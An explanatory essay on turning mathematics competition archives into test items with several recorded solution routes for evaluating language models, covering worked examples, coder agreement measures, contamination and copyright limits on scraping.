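# Building test items with several solution routes from competition problem archives

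## What a multi-route test item is and why evaluators want one

A multi-route test item is a mathematics problem that an evaluator stores with at least two different, valid ways of solving it. Researchers use these items to study how large language models approach a problem, as well as whether they get it right. Most of the material comes from mathematics competitions, whose problems are short and have definite answers. People have published solutions to these problems for decades, often several for the same one.

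### Competitions and their archives

In the United States, the Mathematical Association of America runs the main series of school contests, which starts with the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each has 25 multiple-choice problems with five options. Strong scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has fifteen problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The best of those take the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they write proofs. Many other countries hold national olympiads, and every year their teams meet at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems and is for people under 20.

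For an evaluator, the kind of answer matters more than the level of difficulty. An AIME problem is a final-answer problem, meaning its result is a number or expression that a program can check. A USAMO problem is a proof problem, so somebody has to read the proof. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run the evaluation platform MathArena, report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they needed the official jury to grade models' papers for the 2025 Putnam, the American undergraduate contest. For the 2026 USAMO, they used a panel of language models and then reviewed all the solutions by hand. Most problems in the American archives are final-answer problems. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,409 problems from the American contests, of which 4,780 have a short answer that a program can check and only 310 ask for a proof.

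An answer alone doesn't show the method, so evaluators who care about method ask for a full written solution even where a number would be enough. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) do this with 382 final-answer problems. The known answer makes correctness easier to check, and the written solution shows how the model reached its answer.

The archive that Yue and colleagues used belongs to Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American company that teaches competition mathematics. Its wiki has a page for each problem, with numbered solutions that users can add to and edit. Yue and colleagues found an average of 2.14 written solutions per problem. About half of the problems had more than one, and a problem from the 2019 AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, had fourteen. AoPS also runs a forum, where each thread opens with a problem and users reply with solutions,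 hints and corrections in no set order. For *MathNet*, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,595 PDF volumes of official booklets from 47 countries, because national teams write these solutions themselves, which avoids the noise of a community platform. Some booklets print an alternative under a heading such as "Solution 2", but many give only one solution.

### Two ways to count towers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, illustrate their method with Problem 17 of the 2019 AMC 10A. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, alike except for colour, and builds a tower eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? The five options are 24, 288, 312, 1260 and 40,320 (Random Math, *AMC 10A 2019 Problem 17*).

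The first solution on the wiki page, Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, carries the label "Clever Bijection". A bijection is a pairing between two collections that leaves nothing over on either side. Take any finished tower and put the spare cube on top. The result is an arrangement of all nine cubes. Take the top cube off again and the original tower comes back, so no two towers lead to the same arrangement, and every arrangement of nine comes from some tower. The number of eight-cube towers therefore equals the number of ways to stack all nine cubes. Nine objects that all look different can stand in 9! = 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. Swapping the two reds changes nothing, nor does shuffling the three blues or the four greens, so the solver divides by 2!, 3! and 4!:

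9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 362,880 / 288 = 1260.

The second solution, "Casework", never mentions a ninth cube in the tower. It asks which colour the spare cube has.

- If a red cube is missing, the tower has one red, three blue and four green cubes, and there are 8!/(3! × 4!) = 280 towers.
- If a blue cube is missing, it has two red, two blue and four green, which gives 8!/(2! × 2! × 4!) = 420.
- If a green cube is missing, it has two red, three blue and three green, which gives 8!/(2! × 3! × 3!) = 560.

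The sum is again 1260.

These two texts are solutions. A solution is one written text that solves the problem, whether a person or a model wrote it. A route is the method that a group of solutions share, whatever their wording. Yang and colleagues call routes strategies, and Petrov and colleagues call them techniques or approaches. Solutions and routes do not match one to one. The solution in LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2019 AMC 10A Problem 17*, from a commercial teaching site, is worded quite differently but starts from the same correspondence between towers of eight and towers of nine, so it adds a solution but no new route. The single solution in Random Math's *problem 17* contains two routes, because it first counts by cases and then uses the one-to-one correspondence. The wiki page also links to four videos, and a curator would have to watch them to know which route each one uses.

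The bijection and the casework are this problem's reference routes, the recorded routes against which an evaluator matches a model's solution. Together with the statement and the answer 1260, they make a multi-route item, provided somebody has checked that both routes are valid and that they really differ. They can be treated as different here because a solver can add up the three cases without ever thinking of putting the spare cube back. A strict reader could still object that the casework is the bijection sorted by the colour of the last cube, since the 280 towers without the second red cube correspond exactly to the nine-cube arrangements with a red cube on top, which are two ninths of the 1260.

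Yang and colleagues recorded 217 reference routes for 80 AMC and AIME problems. They deliberately kept some problems with only one solution on AoPS, so not all 80 are multi-route items in the strict sense. Petrov and colleagues require at least three groups of human solutions per problem when they measure how varied a model's solutions are, and 119 of their 382 problems meet this requirement.

### Why one route is not enough

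Until recently, an evaluator could learn a lot from a model's score alone. At the 2024 IMO, Google's system solved four of the six problems, and in 2025 the best models reached gold-medal level but scored below the five human contestants with full marks. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard. Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave the same problems to four other models, and all four scored 42 out of 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired all of MathArena's competition benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME and USAMO, partly because the top models had no room left to improve on them.

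Models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in the range of methods they produce. When Yang and colleagues asked four models for one solution to each of their 80 problems, every model got more than 95% right. When they asked for several distinct solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid routes in total, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 110, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each produced about 150. These counts reveal differences that the accuracy scores do not, but they are a rough guide to what the models know, because each model had one attempt per problem and some of the gap may reflect how long a model keeps listing alternatives before it stops. Petrov and colleagues found a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of their thirteen main models but ranked tenth for variety, although all thirteen had similar variety scores.

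Evaluators can use multi-route items to study the variety in one model's solutions or to compare different models. The comparison depends more heavily on the item having several routes. If a problem has only one route, any two models that solve it must have taken that route, so their agreement doesn't show whether they reason alike. This matters when, for instance, one model checks another's work, because the check is less useful if both models reason in the same way.

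Suppose two models both solve the cube problem by the bijection. They could have used cases, so the problem didn't force them to agree. Training may have given both a general habit of looking for correspondences before counting, or both may have trained on the same AoPS page, where the bijection comes first and is described as "clever". The bijection may simply be the better method, since it needs one fraction instead of three, and any competent solver would tend to pick it. They could also have agreed by chance, since two solvers who each chose between these routes by coin toss would agree half the time. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than a single item, and is more likely to succeed with a large set of items, repeated attempts, and some knowledge of which routes each model can use.

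Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one model keeps choosing the bijection over many attempts and the other keeps choosing casework, they have different habits, whatever the cause. Evaluators can't detect this difference with a single-route problem when both models solve it correctly.

### Judges, contamination and two measures of agreement

In this field, a judge is a language model that decides whether a solution is correct or whether two solutions use the same route. Petrov and colleagues use GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for both jobs. Judges cost much less than expert readers and often agree with them, but researchers have found that judges tend to favour their own output, longer answers, and whichever of two texts comes first.

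Contamination is the presence of a test problem, its answer or its solutions in a model's training data. Competition problems are especially prone to it because they are freely available online and developers often train on them (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). The usual worry is that contamination inflates scores. With multi-route items, it can also make recall look like a choice of method, since a model that has memorised an archive page has memorised a route along with the answer.

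Cohen's kappa measures how well two coders agree when they sort the same material into categories. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people labelling at random will still match some of the time. Kappa removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To calculate the expected agreement, one multiplies the share of cases that the first coder puts into each category by the share that the second coder puts there, then adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yang and colleagues' human coders agreed on 93.3% of their decisions about routes, with a kappa of 0.865. These figures imply an expected agreement of about 50%, so the coders exceeded chance by about 43 of a possible 50 percentage points.

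Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In the same study, two language models labelled 924 solutions. They agreed on validity in 93.9% of cases and on the route in only 85.4%, yet kappa was 0.651 for validity and 0.805 for the route. This is probably because most of the solutions were valid, and two coders who label nearly every solution "valid" will agree very often by chance.

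Kappa can only be computed for a fixed set of labels. When two curators group solutions in their own ways, without shared names for the groups, we can compare their groupings with the Rand index. This is the share of solution pairs on which the curators agree, either because both put the two solutions together or because both kept them apart. Take four solutions to the cube problem: the wiki's bijection, the one from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, the wiki's casework, and a solution by GPT-5.4 that starts from all 3⁸ = 6,561 colourings of eight cubes and subtracts those with too many cubes of some colour. One curator groups GPT-5.4's solution with the casework, as Yang and colleagues did, and another gives it its own group. The curators differ on one of the six pairs, so the Rand index is 5/6, or about 83%.

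The plain index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it gives high scores when there are many small groups and any sensible grouping would put most pairs in different groups. It measures only how closely two groupings agree, so a high score doesn't show that either is right. Petrov and colleagues use it to test whether a judge groups part of a set of solutions consistently with how it grouped them within the full set.

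### What a curator has to settle

Anyone turning an archive page into an item must first decide when two texts count as two routes, and GPT-5.4's subtraction shows how quickly reasonable people disagree about that. The solutions are also public, so every model may have read them, and the problem may no longer test anything. Geometry problems often allow coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers as well as a classical argument, but a set that drew its variety mainly from geometry would reveal little about how models choose routes in number theory. A listed route may also be beyond a particular model, which then has less choice than the item suggests.

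Evaluators disagree most about who should sort the solutions into routes. Yue and colleagues lean toward relying on the archive. They argue that highly redundant solutions are unlikely to survive on a publicly edited wiki, which would make a second posted solution a second route more or less automatically. Yang and colleagues have people read the solutions and draw up the routes afresh for each problem, which takes so much expert time that their set was limited to 80 problems. Petrov and colleagues have a language model group the solutions, which makes it practical to cover hundreds of problems, but the groupings are then only as reliable as the model's judgment.

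## The view that separately posted solutions are already separate routes

The easiest way to sort solutions into routes is to accept the sorting that an archive's users have already done. Two datasets from late 2024 introduced this approach. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024) built the first, CreativeMath, from the AoPS wiki to test whether models could find new solutions to problems that people had already solved. In *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, they write that AoPS "uniquely approximates the complete set of viable human solutions for each problem". HARP, which argues that redundant solutions rarely survive, appeared two months later.

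There are good reasons to treat separately posted solutions as separate routes. Someone adding to a page can see the solutions already there and has little reason to write another unless it differs. If it doesn't, another editor can delete it. The numbering on a page therefore reflects the judgement of people who know competition mathematics well. Many of them made that judgement before anyone thought of using the numbering to compare language models, so neither an evaluator's hypothesis nor a judge's biases could have influenced it. The method also scales, giving Yue and colleagues roughly 2,700 candidate items before anyone had compared two solutions.

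How much the assumption matters depends on how the solutions are used. Ye and colleagues show a model the first few posted solutions to a problem, in the order users uploaded them, and ask for a different one. Three language models judge the new solution, and all three must accept it as correct and a majority must find it different from the ones the model saw. The judges then compare it with the other posted solutions. If it resembles none of them, Ye and colleagues class it as unknown to people, which only makes sense if the page contains nearly every solution people would think of.

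Duplicate solutions do little harm in this design. If the second and fifth solutions on a page use the same method, a new solution that resembles one will resemble the other, and the verdict stays the same. But an evaluator who compares two models has to know whether the second and fifth solutions differ from each other. Ye and colleagues wrote criteria for difference in consultation with mathematicians, but they applied them to the models' solutions and left the posted ones as the wiki's users had numbered them.

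### From a web page to a set of solutions

Yue and colleagues scraped 6,574 wiki pages, one per problem, covering the American contests from 1950 to 2024. The wiki displays formulas as images, so they recovered the mathematics from each image's alt-text, a written substitute stored with the image. On this wiki, the alt-text contains the formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. Without this step, the formulas would be lost. In a plain-text copy of Art of Problem Solving's page on the cube problem, for example, the number is missing from the question of how many "towers with a height cubes" the child can build.

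The program then uses search patterns to split each page into a problem block and solution blocks. It removes usernames, email addresses and lines of links at the ends of solutions, so a route that exists only in a linked video is lost. Yue and colleagues also discarded the titles that users give their solutions, because many, such as "Faster", don't describe a method. That makes sense for a benchmark of answers, but a curator of routes would want to keep titles such as "Clever Bijection" and "Casework", which could serve almost unchanged as labels for two routes.

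Since all the solutions to a problem share a page, writers often refer to one another's solutions with phrases such as "as above". Yue and colleagues removed these references and threw out some solutions in the process. I think the cross-references count partly against the argument about redundancy they make here, because a solution that borrows a step from the one above it shares at least that step. Ye and colleagues likewise observe that later contributors often build on earlier ones, which is a reason to expect overlap as well as variety.

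The program then checks consistency by comparing the boxed answers at the end of the solutions, and it discards the whole problem if any two disagree. This catches copying errors and some wrong solutions, but it is more likely to discard problems with more solutions. If one solution in a hundred had a wrong or badly formatted answer, independently of the others, the check would discard about 2% of problems with two solutions and 13% of those with fourteen. Because the check compares only answers, a faulty argument that reaches the right number still passes, so the check can't establish that a route is valid.

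Next, the researchers removed duplicates, since the same problem can appear in both the AMC 10 and the AMC 12, or in both the USAMO and its junior version. They found most of these with an automatic text comparison and resolved the unclear cases by hand. This left 5,409 problems, about 18% fewer than the number of pages they had scraped. One of the researchers, a former competitor with a perfect AMC 10 score, then labelled the problems by subject and corrected the remaining extraction errors.

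Ye and colleagues used a similar method but included the IMO. They manually removed incomplete entries and problems with images, which left 6,469 problems and 14,223 solutions. That is 2.2 solutions per problem, very close to HARP's 2.14. Both teams scraped largely the same pages, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

In CreativeMath, problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME typically have the most solutions, while AMC 8 and olympiad problems have fewer. Ye and colleagues suggest that easy problems leave little room for different methods and that very hard ones have few workable strategies. The pattern could equally come from readership, because contests that more people practise for attract more people who post solutions. HARP's largest count, fourteen, belongs to an AMC 8 problem, so contest level is a poor guide to how many solutions any single problem has.

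Later choices can also remove the pages with the most solutions. For their experiment, Ye and colleagues drew 50 problems from each of eight contests, and these 400 problems had only 605 solutions, or about 1.5 each. Each problem and all its posted solutions had to fit into a prompt of about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which probably excluded many of the problems with the longest lists of solutions.

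### Forum threads and official booklets

Researchers have since built much larger collections. Project Numina's *AoPS* has 80,661 problems and solutions from the wiki and the forum. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, used the forum alone and started from 1,076,712 topics. They used one language model to keep only the topics whose opening post asked a mathematical question, which left 478,337, and another to find solutions in the replies. This produced about 675,000 question-answer pairs, or 1.4 per remaining topic.

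A thread with three solutions produces three pairs, though nobody has decided whether the three differ. The case for trusting the archive is much weaker for forum threads than for the wiki, because no editor is expected to merge similar replies. A standing notice on Art of Problem Solving's forum tells users to search before they post a problem and not to reply merely that they have solved it, but it doesn't ask for a new method. Every forum post is dated, so a curator can see when a solution became public.

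Forum solutions also tend to be terse. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a user who writes

(x + yz)/2 ≥ √(xyz)

without mentioning that this applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to x and yz. Experienced readers don't need the name, but someone sorting solutions by method might. Because models trained on such short solutions performed worse, Mahdavi and colleagues had a language model rewrite them all in detailed steps. In one case, a reply of three sentences became eight numbered steps, including checks of x = 0, 1 and 2 that the user had left out.

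Having a model rewrite the solutions may well improve them for training, but it makes them a less reliable record of how people solve problems, because the model may have changed the method. For their evaluation set, Mahdavi and colleagues had two models rewrite each solution and removed the problems where the final answers disagreed. A rewrite that replaced the user's method but kept the answer would pass this check.

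Text from official booklets is more trustworthy. MathNet, the collection by Wen and colleagues, contains 30,676 problems, including those on the 2006 to 2024 IMO shortlists, from which each year's six problems are chosen. Language models located each problem and its solution in the booklet and transcribed them. The researchers then compared the transcription with the scanned text, had a model check it against images of the pages, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand. They also stored the problem's author and any hints or remarks. These steps help keep the text accurate, but they don't show how many other ways there are to solve the problem.

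The writers of official solutions usually don't need to look for those other ways. The pamphlets in *AMC 8 Solutions 2014 2019* state that they give at least one solution per problem and that others are possible. One 2014 problem is to find the most likely mix of boys and girls among four children. The official solution lists all sixteen outcomes, but a solver could also count them with binomial coefficients. An evaluator who took the pamphlet as complete would record only one route for a problem that allows two.

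Sometimes a booklet contains more than its headings suggest. The official text for the cube problem, which Random Math reproduces, puts both routes in one solution and adds a note that together they give an extension of Pascal's identity, the rule by which each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. For the cubes, the extended rule is

9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 8!/(1! × 3! × 4!) + 8!/(2! × 2! × 4!) + 8!/(2! × 3! × 3!).

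The left side is the count from the bijection, and the right side is the count from the casework. A program that counts headings would find one solution here and two on the wiki, although both places give the same two routes. It would also miss the note explaining how the routes are related, which is the sort of comment a curator would most want.

### What the rights-holders allow

A curator who wants to publish items has to consider at least two rights-holders. One is the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which holds the copyright in the contest problems, according to a line at the foot of the wiki's problem pages. The MAA also owns the official solutions, and its AMC 8 pamphlets prohibit disseminating them. It does give some users permission to display the problems, including the teaching site behind *2019 AMC 8 Problem 24* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh).

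Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) objects to scraping. In April 2025, someone from the company Stellar Learning asked on the AoPS support forum whether they could scrape the entire wiki for problems and solutions. A user replied "No" and quoted jbarron, who had written on behalf of AoPS, "We do not allow or consent to any form of web/data scraping". The statement covers all of AoPS's sites. CreativeMath and HARP both predate this exchange, though the thread doesn't show when jbarron first wrote the statement.

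The company has also acted against MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions that was for years a standard test of language models. On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025) asked the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face to remove it. The company had compared MATH with Alcumus, its own practice system, and found that more than 10,000 of the problems were nearly identical in wording. Its staff had written some of these problems and all of their solutions. The other problems came from contests, and the company used them with permission. A month earlier, Yue and colleagues had noted that MATH appeared to come from an older version of Alcumus.

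Hugging Face complied, and its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now carries a message that access is disabled because of a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on online copyright. UK Government BEIS's *MATH*, a page in a library of model evaluations, lists the dataset as unavailable as of 16 January 2025. Other copies remained in circulation, and on 10 January a contributor to a discussion on GitHub (2025) was already directing users to one under a different name.

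This episode leaves the legal position of datasets built from the wiki unclear, because the notice concerned solutions by AoPS's employees, with one solution to each problem, whereas the wiki's solutions come from its users. Curators can reduce the risk by describing each route in their own words and linking to the page instead of republishing the solutions, since copyright protects the wording of a solution but not the mathematical method. They would still need the MAA's permission to reprint the problem.

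### Counting routes by hand

The main objection to the view is that a count of solutions is not a count of routes, and it takes only an easy problem to show this. Problem 1 of the 2024 AMC 8 asks for the last digit of

222,222 − 22,222 − 2,222 − 222 − 22 − 2.

A dataset on Hugging Face stores the solutions from the wiki page as separate rows. One row subtracts only the last digits, so 2 − 2 gives 0, and taking away 2 each time after that gives 8, 6, 4 and 2. Another begins with the instruction to take the units digit of each number and subtract, which is the same route. A third ends with a number whose last digits are 32, which fits a solver who did the whole subtraction and got 197,532. The three rows therefore give two routes. The redundancy that Yue and colleagues thought unlikely remains on this public page, though the problem is very simple and a new method is hard to find.

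Problem 24 of the 2019 AMC 8 has fourteen posted solutions, which are harder to dismiss as repetition. In triangle ABC, which has area 360, point D lies on side AC with AD:DC = 1:2. Point E is the midpoint of BD, and line AE meets BC at F. The solver has to find the area of triangle EBF, which is 30. Working through the problem shows how many routes it can reasonably have.

- **Areas.** LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's hint recommends comparing triangles by their bases. D splits the large triangle into ABD, with area 120, and CBD, with area 240. E halves both, so ABE has area 60, CBE has 120, and ACE has 60 + 120 = 180. Since ABE and ACE share the side AE, BF:FC = 60:180 = 1:3. Triangle EBF is therefore a quarter of CBE, or 30.
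- **Mass points.** The solver imagines weights at the corners. Weights of 2 at A and 1 at C balance at D, which then carries 3. E is the midpoint of BD, so B must also weigh 3. B and C then balance at F, with BF:FC = 1:3 again. F carries 4 against A's 2, which makes EF a third of AF. The area is a third of a quarter of 360.
- **A parallel line.** Draw a line through D parallel to AF, meeting BC at G. Because E is the midpoint of BD, F is the midpoint of BG. Because D is a third of the way from A to C, G is a third of the way from F to C. So BF = FG = FC/3.
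- **Coordinates.** Put B at (0, 0), C at (12, 0) and A at (0, 60), which gives the right area. Then D is (4, 40), E is (2, 20), and the line AE reaches BC at F = (3, 0). The area is ½ × 3 × 20 = 30.
- **Menelaus's theorem.** This theorem relates the ratios in which a line cuts the three sides of a triangle, extended if necessary. For triangle BCD and the line AF, it gives (BF/FC) × (CA/AD) × (DE/EB) = 1. The last two ratios are 3 and 1, so BF/FC = 1/3.

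A determined solver could add to this list, but it is hard to imagine fourteen methods that differ as much as these five. Even five may be too many. Art of Problem Solving's *Mass points* describes that technique as a use of "a local coordinate system", so a strict reader might group it with the coordinate method. A stricter reader could count a single route, because all five find where F divides BC and then work out an area. The page's numbering shows only that its editors kept fourteen texts, not how many routes those texts contain.

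Yue and colleagues seem to allow for some repetition. They call the fourteen solutions distinct, but also propose using multiple solutions to study how rephrasing the examples in a prompt affects a model. That use works best if some of the solutions express the same idea in other words.

Treating each posted solution as a separate reference route can make two models appear to take different routes when they took the same one. Suppose three of a problem's posted solutions use mass points, and two models also use mass points. If each model's answer is matched to one of those three solutions at random, the models will receive the same label only a third of the time.

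The number of posted solutions is more useful for finding problems to examine. If each solution after the first had a 50% chance of repeating the first one's method, a page with two solutions would have only one route half the time, and a page with five about 6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because contributors read and build on one another's work. Even so, a curator who starts with the longest pages will waste little effort on problems with a single route, and can then read the solutions to identify the routes.

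## The view that people must define the routes, problem by problem

Researchers in mathematics education had to sort solutions into routes before evaluators did, because they wanted to measure how flexibly students think. Roza Leikin of the University of Haifa and her colleagues use multiple-solution tasks, which explicitly require students to solve a problem in several ways. Someone who understands the problem has to read each student's solutions and decide which belong together, because counting them isn't enough to measure flexibility.

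### Multiple-solution tasks and their scores

In *Multiple solutions for a problem*, Levav-Waynberg and Leikin (2010) treat two solutions as different if they use different representations of a concept, different theorems or definitions from the same topic, or tools from different branches of mathematics. In geometry, two solutions also count as different if they add different extra lines to the figure.

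Leikin calls a collection of solutions a solution space. A problem's expert solution space contains the solutions that the researcher or an expert mathematician knows at a given time, so it can grow. An individual solution space contains one person's solutions, divided into those the person can find alone and those they need help to find. A collective solution space contains a group's solutions. In these terms, an AoPS page is a collective solution space, and a curator who turns it into reference routes is trying to build an expert one.

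One of the tasks concerns a circle with centre O and diameter AB. Points D and E lie on the circle so that DO is parallel to EB, and the lines AD and BE meet at C. Students have to prove that CB = AB in as many ways as they can. Levav-Waynberg and Leikin give four proofs:

- The midline proof uses the fact that O is the midpoint of AB. Since DO is parallel to BC, it is a midline of triangle ABC and half as long as BC. DO is also a radius, so it is half as long as AB.
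- The similarity proof compares triangles AOD and ABC, which have the same angles. AO and DO are equal, so AB and BC must be equal too.
- The angle proof shows that the angles at A and C both equal angle ADO, which makes ABC isosceles.
- The parallelogram proof extends DO to F, on the far side of the circle, and draws FB. Equal angles make FB parallel to CD, so DFBC is a parallelogram and CB = DF. DF and AB are both diameters.

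The researchers grouped the midline, similarity and angle proofs together. They put the parallelogram proof in a separate group because it needs a special construction.

The scoring has three components. Fluency is n, the number of acceptable solutions a student gives. For flexibility, the student earns 10 points for the opening solution and for any later one from a new group, 1 point for a clearly different solution from a group already used, and 0.1 for a near repeat. Originality depends on how many students in the class used the same group. It is worth 10 points if fewer than 15% did, 1 point if 15% to 40% did, and 0.1 if more did. The creativity score is then

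n × the sum of (flexibility × originality) over the student's solutions.

Levav-Waynberg and Leikin apply this to three students in the tenth grade.

| Student | Proofs, in order | Flexibility × originality | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | midline, angle, parallelogram | 10 × 0.1, 1 × 0.1, 10 × 10 | 3 × 101.1 = 303.3 |
| Beth | similarity, angle, midline | 10 × 0.1, 1 × 0.1, 1 × 0.1 | 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 |
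| Jo | angle, midline | 10 × 0.1, 1 × 0.1 | 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 |

Ben and Beth both gave three correct proofs, and nearly all of the difference between their scores comes from one grouping decision. If the researchers had grouped the parallelogram proof with the others, it would have earned 1 × 0.1, and Ben would have scored 3.6, the same as Beth. The researchers' definition of a different solution doesn't settle how to group the proofs, because the midline and similarity proofs rely on different theorems and still share a group. Researchers in the field also have doubts about the scoring. *Evaluating the potential of tasks to occasion mathematical creativity* uses fifth-graders' work on three tasks to illustrate the dilemmas in measuring all three components.

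The method is practical in schools because a few problems are enough to test many students. Levav-Waynberg and Leikin gave 52 students three tests of two problems each, so they needed only six expert solution spaces. For *The role of multiple solution tasks in developing knowledge and creativity in geometry* (2012), they followed 303 students in 14 classes for a school year. An evaluator of language models has few solvers but needs many problems, and each new problem requires a new expert solution space.

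### Reference routes for eighty problems

Yang and colleagues cite the 2012 study as one source of their definition of a route. Their 217 reference routes are the fullest attempt so far to apply Leikin's approach to an archive. They define a route by its decisive reasoning move, the one that determines the structure of the argument. This may be the idea that makes the problem tractable or a late step that completes the solution. Differences in algebraic manipulation, order of calculation or style of explanation don't create a new route. Models received much the same definition in the prompt that asked them for several solutions.

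A route's label applies only within its own problem. "Casework" on a counting problem and "casework" on a geometry problem may have nothing in common, and the coders never try to match labels across problems. For each route they record a name, a summary and the key steps, and for some routes they add a note listing methods to treat as equivalent. On some problems they also specify which part of the solution to compare.

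Problem 13 of the 2024 AIME I needs such a restriction. The solver must find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then the smallest m such that p² divides m⁴ + 1. The prime is 17 and m is 110. The coders look only at how a solution finds m once it has p, so two models that find the prime differently can still share a route.

Yang and colleagues record three routes for that step. The first expresses the solutions as powers of a single number, called a primitive root. The second, "direct lifting", starts from a number that works for 17, such as 8, and looks for a k that makes 8 + 17k work for 17² = 289. Expanding (8 + 17k)⁴ + 1 and dropping multiples of 289 leaves 4097 + 2048 × 17k. Dividing by 17 gives 241 + 2048k, which is a multiple of 17 when k = 6, and 8 + 17 × 6 = 110. The third uses Hensel's lemma, a general theorem about this kind of lifting, whose formula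 comes from the same expansion. The solver either quotes the theorem or derives the special case, which looks more like a difference in explanation than a decisive move. The coders' note on the Hensel route lists "direct quartic lifting" as equivalent, and a stricter reader would record two routes.

### What the coders' agreement measures

To test whether people could define routes consistently, Yang and colleagues had two pairs of coders work independently on 30 of the problems. One pair coded 14 problems and agreed on 89.3% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.786. The other pair coded 16 and agreed on 96.9%, with a kappa of 0.934. The pooled agreement was 93.3%, with a kappa of 0.865. The coders then discussed their disagreements, settled on a scheme and applied it to the other 50 problems.

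The coders often chose different names for their routes, so the researchers had to align the names before calculating agreement. For each problem, they set up temporary slots, assigned each coder's routes to them, and counted how often both coders had filled a slot or both had left it empty. Aligning the names requires judging which routes are the same. If one coder writes "area subtraction" and the other writes "complement of the region", whoever puts both in one slot has settled a possible disagreement before the count begins. The kappa of 0.865 therefore measures agreement after alignment, and agreement on the coders' raw labels would presumably be lower.

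The number of slots also affects the agreement rate. The 30 problems had 180 slots, or six each, but the full set averages only 2.71 routes per problem. If these 30 were typical, each coder filled about 81 slots and left more than half empty. Any slot that both left empty counted as agreement. The coders disagreed on 12 slots, so they would have agreed on about 86% of the slots that at least one of them used. Kappa partly corrects for the agreement on empty slots.

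Two coders could also fill the same slots and list identical routes, yet disagree about which posted solution belongs to which route.

### Matching a model's solution to a route

Once the reference routes exist, language models do most of the matching. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash the problem, its reference routes, one model-written solution, and four human-coded examples. Each AI coder recorded whether the solution was valid and reached the right result, then assigned it to a reference route or marked it "novel" or "uncertain". Their codes differed on 184 of the 924 solutions, about one in five, and people settled those cases.

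People also checked samples of the labels on which the two AI coders had agreed. They confirmed the validity verdict in 99.6% of 267 cases, but the route in only 84.7% of 261 (kappa 0.793). That kappa is close to the 0.805 between the two AI coders, and lower than one would hope. If the AI coders made mistakes independently, they would seldom make the same one, so a label they shared would nearly always be right. Either they misread the same borderline solutions in the same way, or the borderlines are so unclear that careful people would also disagree. If the sample is typical, a person would change the route on roughly 110 of the 740 solutions on which the AI coders agreed.

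GPT-5.4 was also one of the four models whose solutions were under study, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closely related to the second AI coder. A judge's bias toward its own output probably matters less in choosing labels than in awarding marks, but it could still affect the use of the label "novel", which adds to a model's count of routes.

### Three routes through a hexagon

Yang and colleagues illustrate the boundary between routes with Problem 24 of the 2018 AMC 10B. ABCDEF is a regular hexagon with side 1, and X, Y and Z are the midpoints of AB, CD and EF. The solver has to find the area of the smaller hexagon where triangles ACE and XYZ overlap. The answer is 15√3/32 (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, *2018 AMC 10B Problem 24*).

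Art of Problem Solving's *2018 AMC 10B Problems/Problem 24* has eight solutions under five titles: "Area Addition", "Area Subtraction", "Partition the Hexagon", "Trigonometry" and "Linear Transformation". Yang and colleagues reduce them to three routes.

- The decomposition route cuts the overlap, or the area around it, into standard shapes and calculates their sizes. XYZ, for instance, has side 3/2 and area 18√3/32. Its three corners stick out beyond ACE, and each is a right triangle with legs 1/4 and √3/4 and an area of √3/32. Subtracting the corners leaves 15√3/32.
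- The partition route uses symmetry to cut the figure into equal pieces and counts them. The large hexagon, with area 3√3/2, splits into 48 congruent right triangles, and 15 of them lie in the overlap.
- The transformation route skews the figure into a more convenient shape, which leaves ratios of areas unchanged. One can, for example, turn ACE into a right triangle with both legs equal to 4 and area 8. The sides of XYZ then cut off three corners of area 1 each, so the overlap is 5/8 of ACE, and 5/8 of 3√3/4 is 15√3/32.

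Adding areas and subtracting areas count as the same route because the definition does not depend on the order of calculation. The trigonometric solution also counts as this route, since it subtracts corner triangles and uses trigonometry only to find lengths.

One of the two partition solutions is harder to classify. It divides a triangle in the middle of the overlap into two right triangles congruent to the three around it, which makes five equal pieces. A coder could reasonably call this a decomposition. Suppose one coder did so, another kept it with the partition route, and they agreed about everything else. Both would fill the same three slots, so the slot method would show perfect agreement. But they would differ on 6 of the 28 pairs of solutions, which gives a Rand index of about 79%.

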